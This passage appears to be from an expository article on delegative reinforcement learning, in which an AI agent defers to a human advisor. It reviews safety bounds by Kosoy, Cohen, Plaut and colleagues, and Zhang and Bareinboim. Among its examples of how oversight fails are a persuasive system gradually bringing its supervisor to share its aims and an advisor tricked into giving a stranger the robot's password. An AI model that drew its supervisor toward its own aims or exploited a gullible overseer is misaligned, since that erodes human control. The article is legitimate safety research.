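For example, suppose a surgical robot could move a sensor to a place where it always reports a stable patient. Under one hypothesis the sensor still works there, and under another its readings become meaningless. The robot cannot tell which hypothesis is true by moving the sensor, because the readings would be the same in both cases. But if the surgeon never moves the sensor under the second hypothesis, the action fails the safety check and the robot delegates.

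This protection also depends on the assumption that the advisor's actions never lead from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one. A surgeon who can be talked into giving a stranger the robot's password violates this assumption. The robot may then learn that handing over the password is acceptable, after which the stranger supplies the advice. According to MIRI, the method ensures under certain assumptions that nobody ever tampers with the agent's reward or advice, and that not even the advisor can lead the agent into a corrupt state. The second claim only restates the assumption, so it doesn't show that the method defends against a gullible advisor. The first is a little too strong, because the agent may discard the true hypothesis and then enter a trap.

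Real corruption is also often gradual. A supervisor who works with a persuasive system for years may come to share its aims without any single step that a sane advisor would refuse. Kosoy concedes that sharply dividing states into corrupt and uncorrupted is extremely simplified, and proposes limiting how far the agent's behaviour may depart from the advisor's. A strict version would require that the agent never be more than k times as likely as the advisor to produce any course of events. If the advisor has a one in 10,000 chance of causing lasting damage over the whole run and k is 10, the agent's chance is at most one in 1,000. This would cover both gradual drift and rare slips, but k would have to be enormous to allow the 20-step plan above. The bound also assumes that the agent can compare itself with the real advisor rather than a flawed imitation.

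Cohen's post describes a different kind of corruption, in an agent that correctly learns human values from its observations. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince the agent that everyone is better off dead, and cosmic rays could flip the bits in its memory to produce that sequence. The probability is minute but positive, so nobody can prove that the agent will be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. Cohen suggests that designers may have to settle for asymptotic safety, and asks whether they can aim for anything stronger.

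Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning is safe "not just asymptotically". Both are right, because they mean different things. Kosoy's theorem limits the total expected loss from the first step onwards, which is stronger than a guarantee about the distant future but weaker than safety with probability 1. A regret bound covers only the harm that better actions could have avoided. Cosmic rays that strike regardless of what the agent does would also harm the best policy, so they need not add to regret.

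### Emergencies the advisor cannot end

ε-sanity becomes an extreme demand when a disaster is already under way. Suppose a reactor has some chance of exploding on every step until someone finds the shutdown code. Every wasted step then carries a risk of permanent loss, so an advisor who never destroys long-run value would have to act optimally throughout. Kosoy developed a variant for this case.

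The variant divides the uncorrupted states into safe and dangerous ones. In safe states, the advisor must be sane as before. In dangerous states, a small probability δ of disaster on each step is acceptable. If the best policy ends the emergency in about τ steps, normalized regret is of order

δ · τ^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(−3/4),

provided that disasters are frequent compared with the agent's horizon and that τ is short compared with it.

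Kosoy's example is much like the reactor. The right code has n binary digits. The advisor types and deletes digits at random. But when a complete code is on the screen, the advisor sometimes submits it if it is right and almost never submits it if it is wrong. The agent has a fixed number of hypotheses about the code. It can type in a candidate and let the advisor decide whether to submit it.

With n = 30 and the values in Kosoy's example, the risk of disaster is about one in 24 million per step. The advisor alone needs roughly a billion steps to find the code, so disaster will almost certainly come first. Someone who knew the code could enter it in about 30 steps, at a total risk of roughly one in a million. The agent's risk is of order n^(−1/4), which goes to zero as n grows, while the advisor's approaches 1. But this bound falls slowly. Ignoring constants, it is 0.43 at n = 30 and reaches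 0.1 only at n = 10,000.

### An advisor who sees what the agent cannot

The theorems of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent observes the whole state. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which it does not. A physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. An automated agent sees the patient's hormone level but, for privacy reasons, not the patient's mood or finances, which affect how well the drug works. The table gives the probability that a patient with a low hormone level is healthy after the decision. The four kinds of patient are equally common.

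| Mood and finances | Without the drug | With the drug | Physician's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, wealthy | 0.2 | 0.9 | no drug |
| Positive, poor | 0.9 | 0.2 | drug |
| Negative, wealthy | 0.8 | 0.3 | drug |
| Negative, poor | 0.3 | 0.8 | no drug |

The physician always makes the worse choice and averages 0.25. The agent cannot tell the four cases apart, so each of its actions averages 0.55. More experience would not raise this, because the agent already knows the averages exactly. But if it hears the physician's choice first and does the opposite, it averages 0.85. Even very bad advice can therefore be valuable when it carries information the agent cannot get any other way.

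An agent that delegates cannot use the advice in this way, because the advisor's action takes effect before the agent sees it. It can only delegate, which yields 0.25, or act alone, which yields 0.55. With a physician who always made the better choice, delegating would yield 0.85, and an agent that stopped delegating would lose 0.30 per patient forever. Its regret would grow linearly, even though the example contains no traps and the agent has nothing left to learn about the drug.

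Zhang and Bareinboim prove that an agent can drop its advisor without loss if the advisor's decisions depend only on things the agent also observes. They recommend keeping a person involved while that person has relevant information that the agent lacks. Their model assumes that the advisor's way of deciding doesn't change. A physician who noticed that the agent always did the opposite of what they advised would probably start to answer differently, and the agent would have to relearn what the answers meant.

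### Late, costly and rationed advice

Penalizing each delegation changes little if the agent delegates rarely. Kosoy notes that the theorem for the β-rational advisor still holds with such a penalty. Over a million steps, the agent in that theorem delegates on the order of 10,000 times. If each penalty equals the maximum reward for one step, the penalties total about 1 per cent of the reward the agent could earn, and this share falls as the horizon grows.

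Delay is harder to handle. In Kosoy's protocol, the advisor acts in the same step in which the agent delegates, so the theorem does not cover answers that arrive later. If the agent can wait safely, the time lost is roughly the number of requests multiplied by the delay. With 100 delegations over 100 million steps, a delay of 10,000 steps per answer adds at most 0.01 to normalized regret. The querying algorithm of Plaut and colleagues makes about 34,000 queries in a million steps, so with a delay of 30 steps per answer, waiting would take up the whole run.

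Often the agent cannot stop and wait for an answer. The car moves four squares per step and needs six squares to stop. If an answer takes three steps, the car covers 12 squares before it arrives, so it must ask while it still has at least 18 free squares ahead. It therefore has to notice that it will need help before the danger is close, and it needs a fallback, in this case braking, if no answer arrives.

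A cap on requests can also improve the advice. The Claude Code users who accepted 93 per cent of approval requests paid less attention over time, so an agent that asks constantly may raise its advisor's error rate. But a cap that is too low leaves the agent without information it needs. In learning problems with few hypotheses, the necessary number of requests grows slowly with the horizon, so a moderate cap may do little harm.

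When the advisor sees what the agent cannot, the benefit of advice depends on how often the agent receives it. Zhang and Bareinboim capped the share of the time their agent could use the physician's advice, and compared its reward with that of an agent that always received the advice and one that never did. With caps of 10, 50 and 90 per cent, the agent got about 11, 46 and 88 per cent of the possible improvement. The benefit was roughly proportional to the amount of advice because each answer concerned only the current patient and gave the agent no information about the next one.
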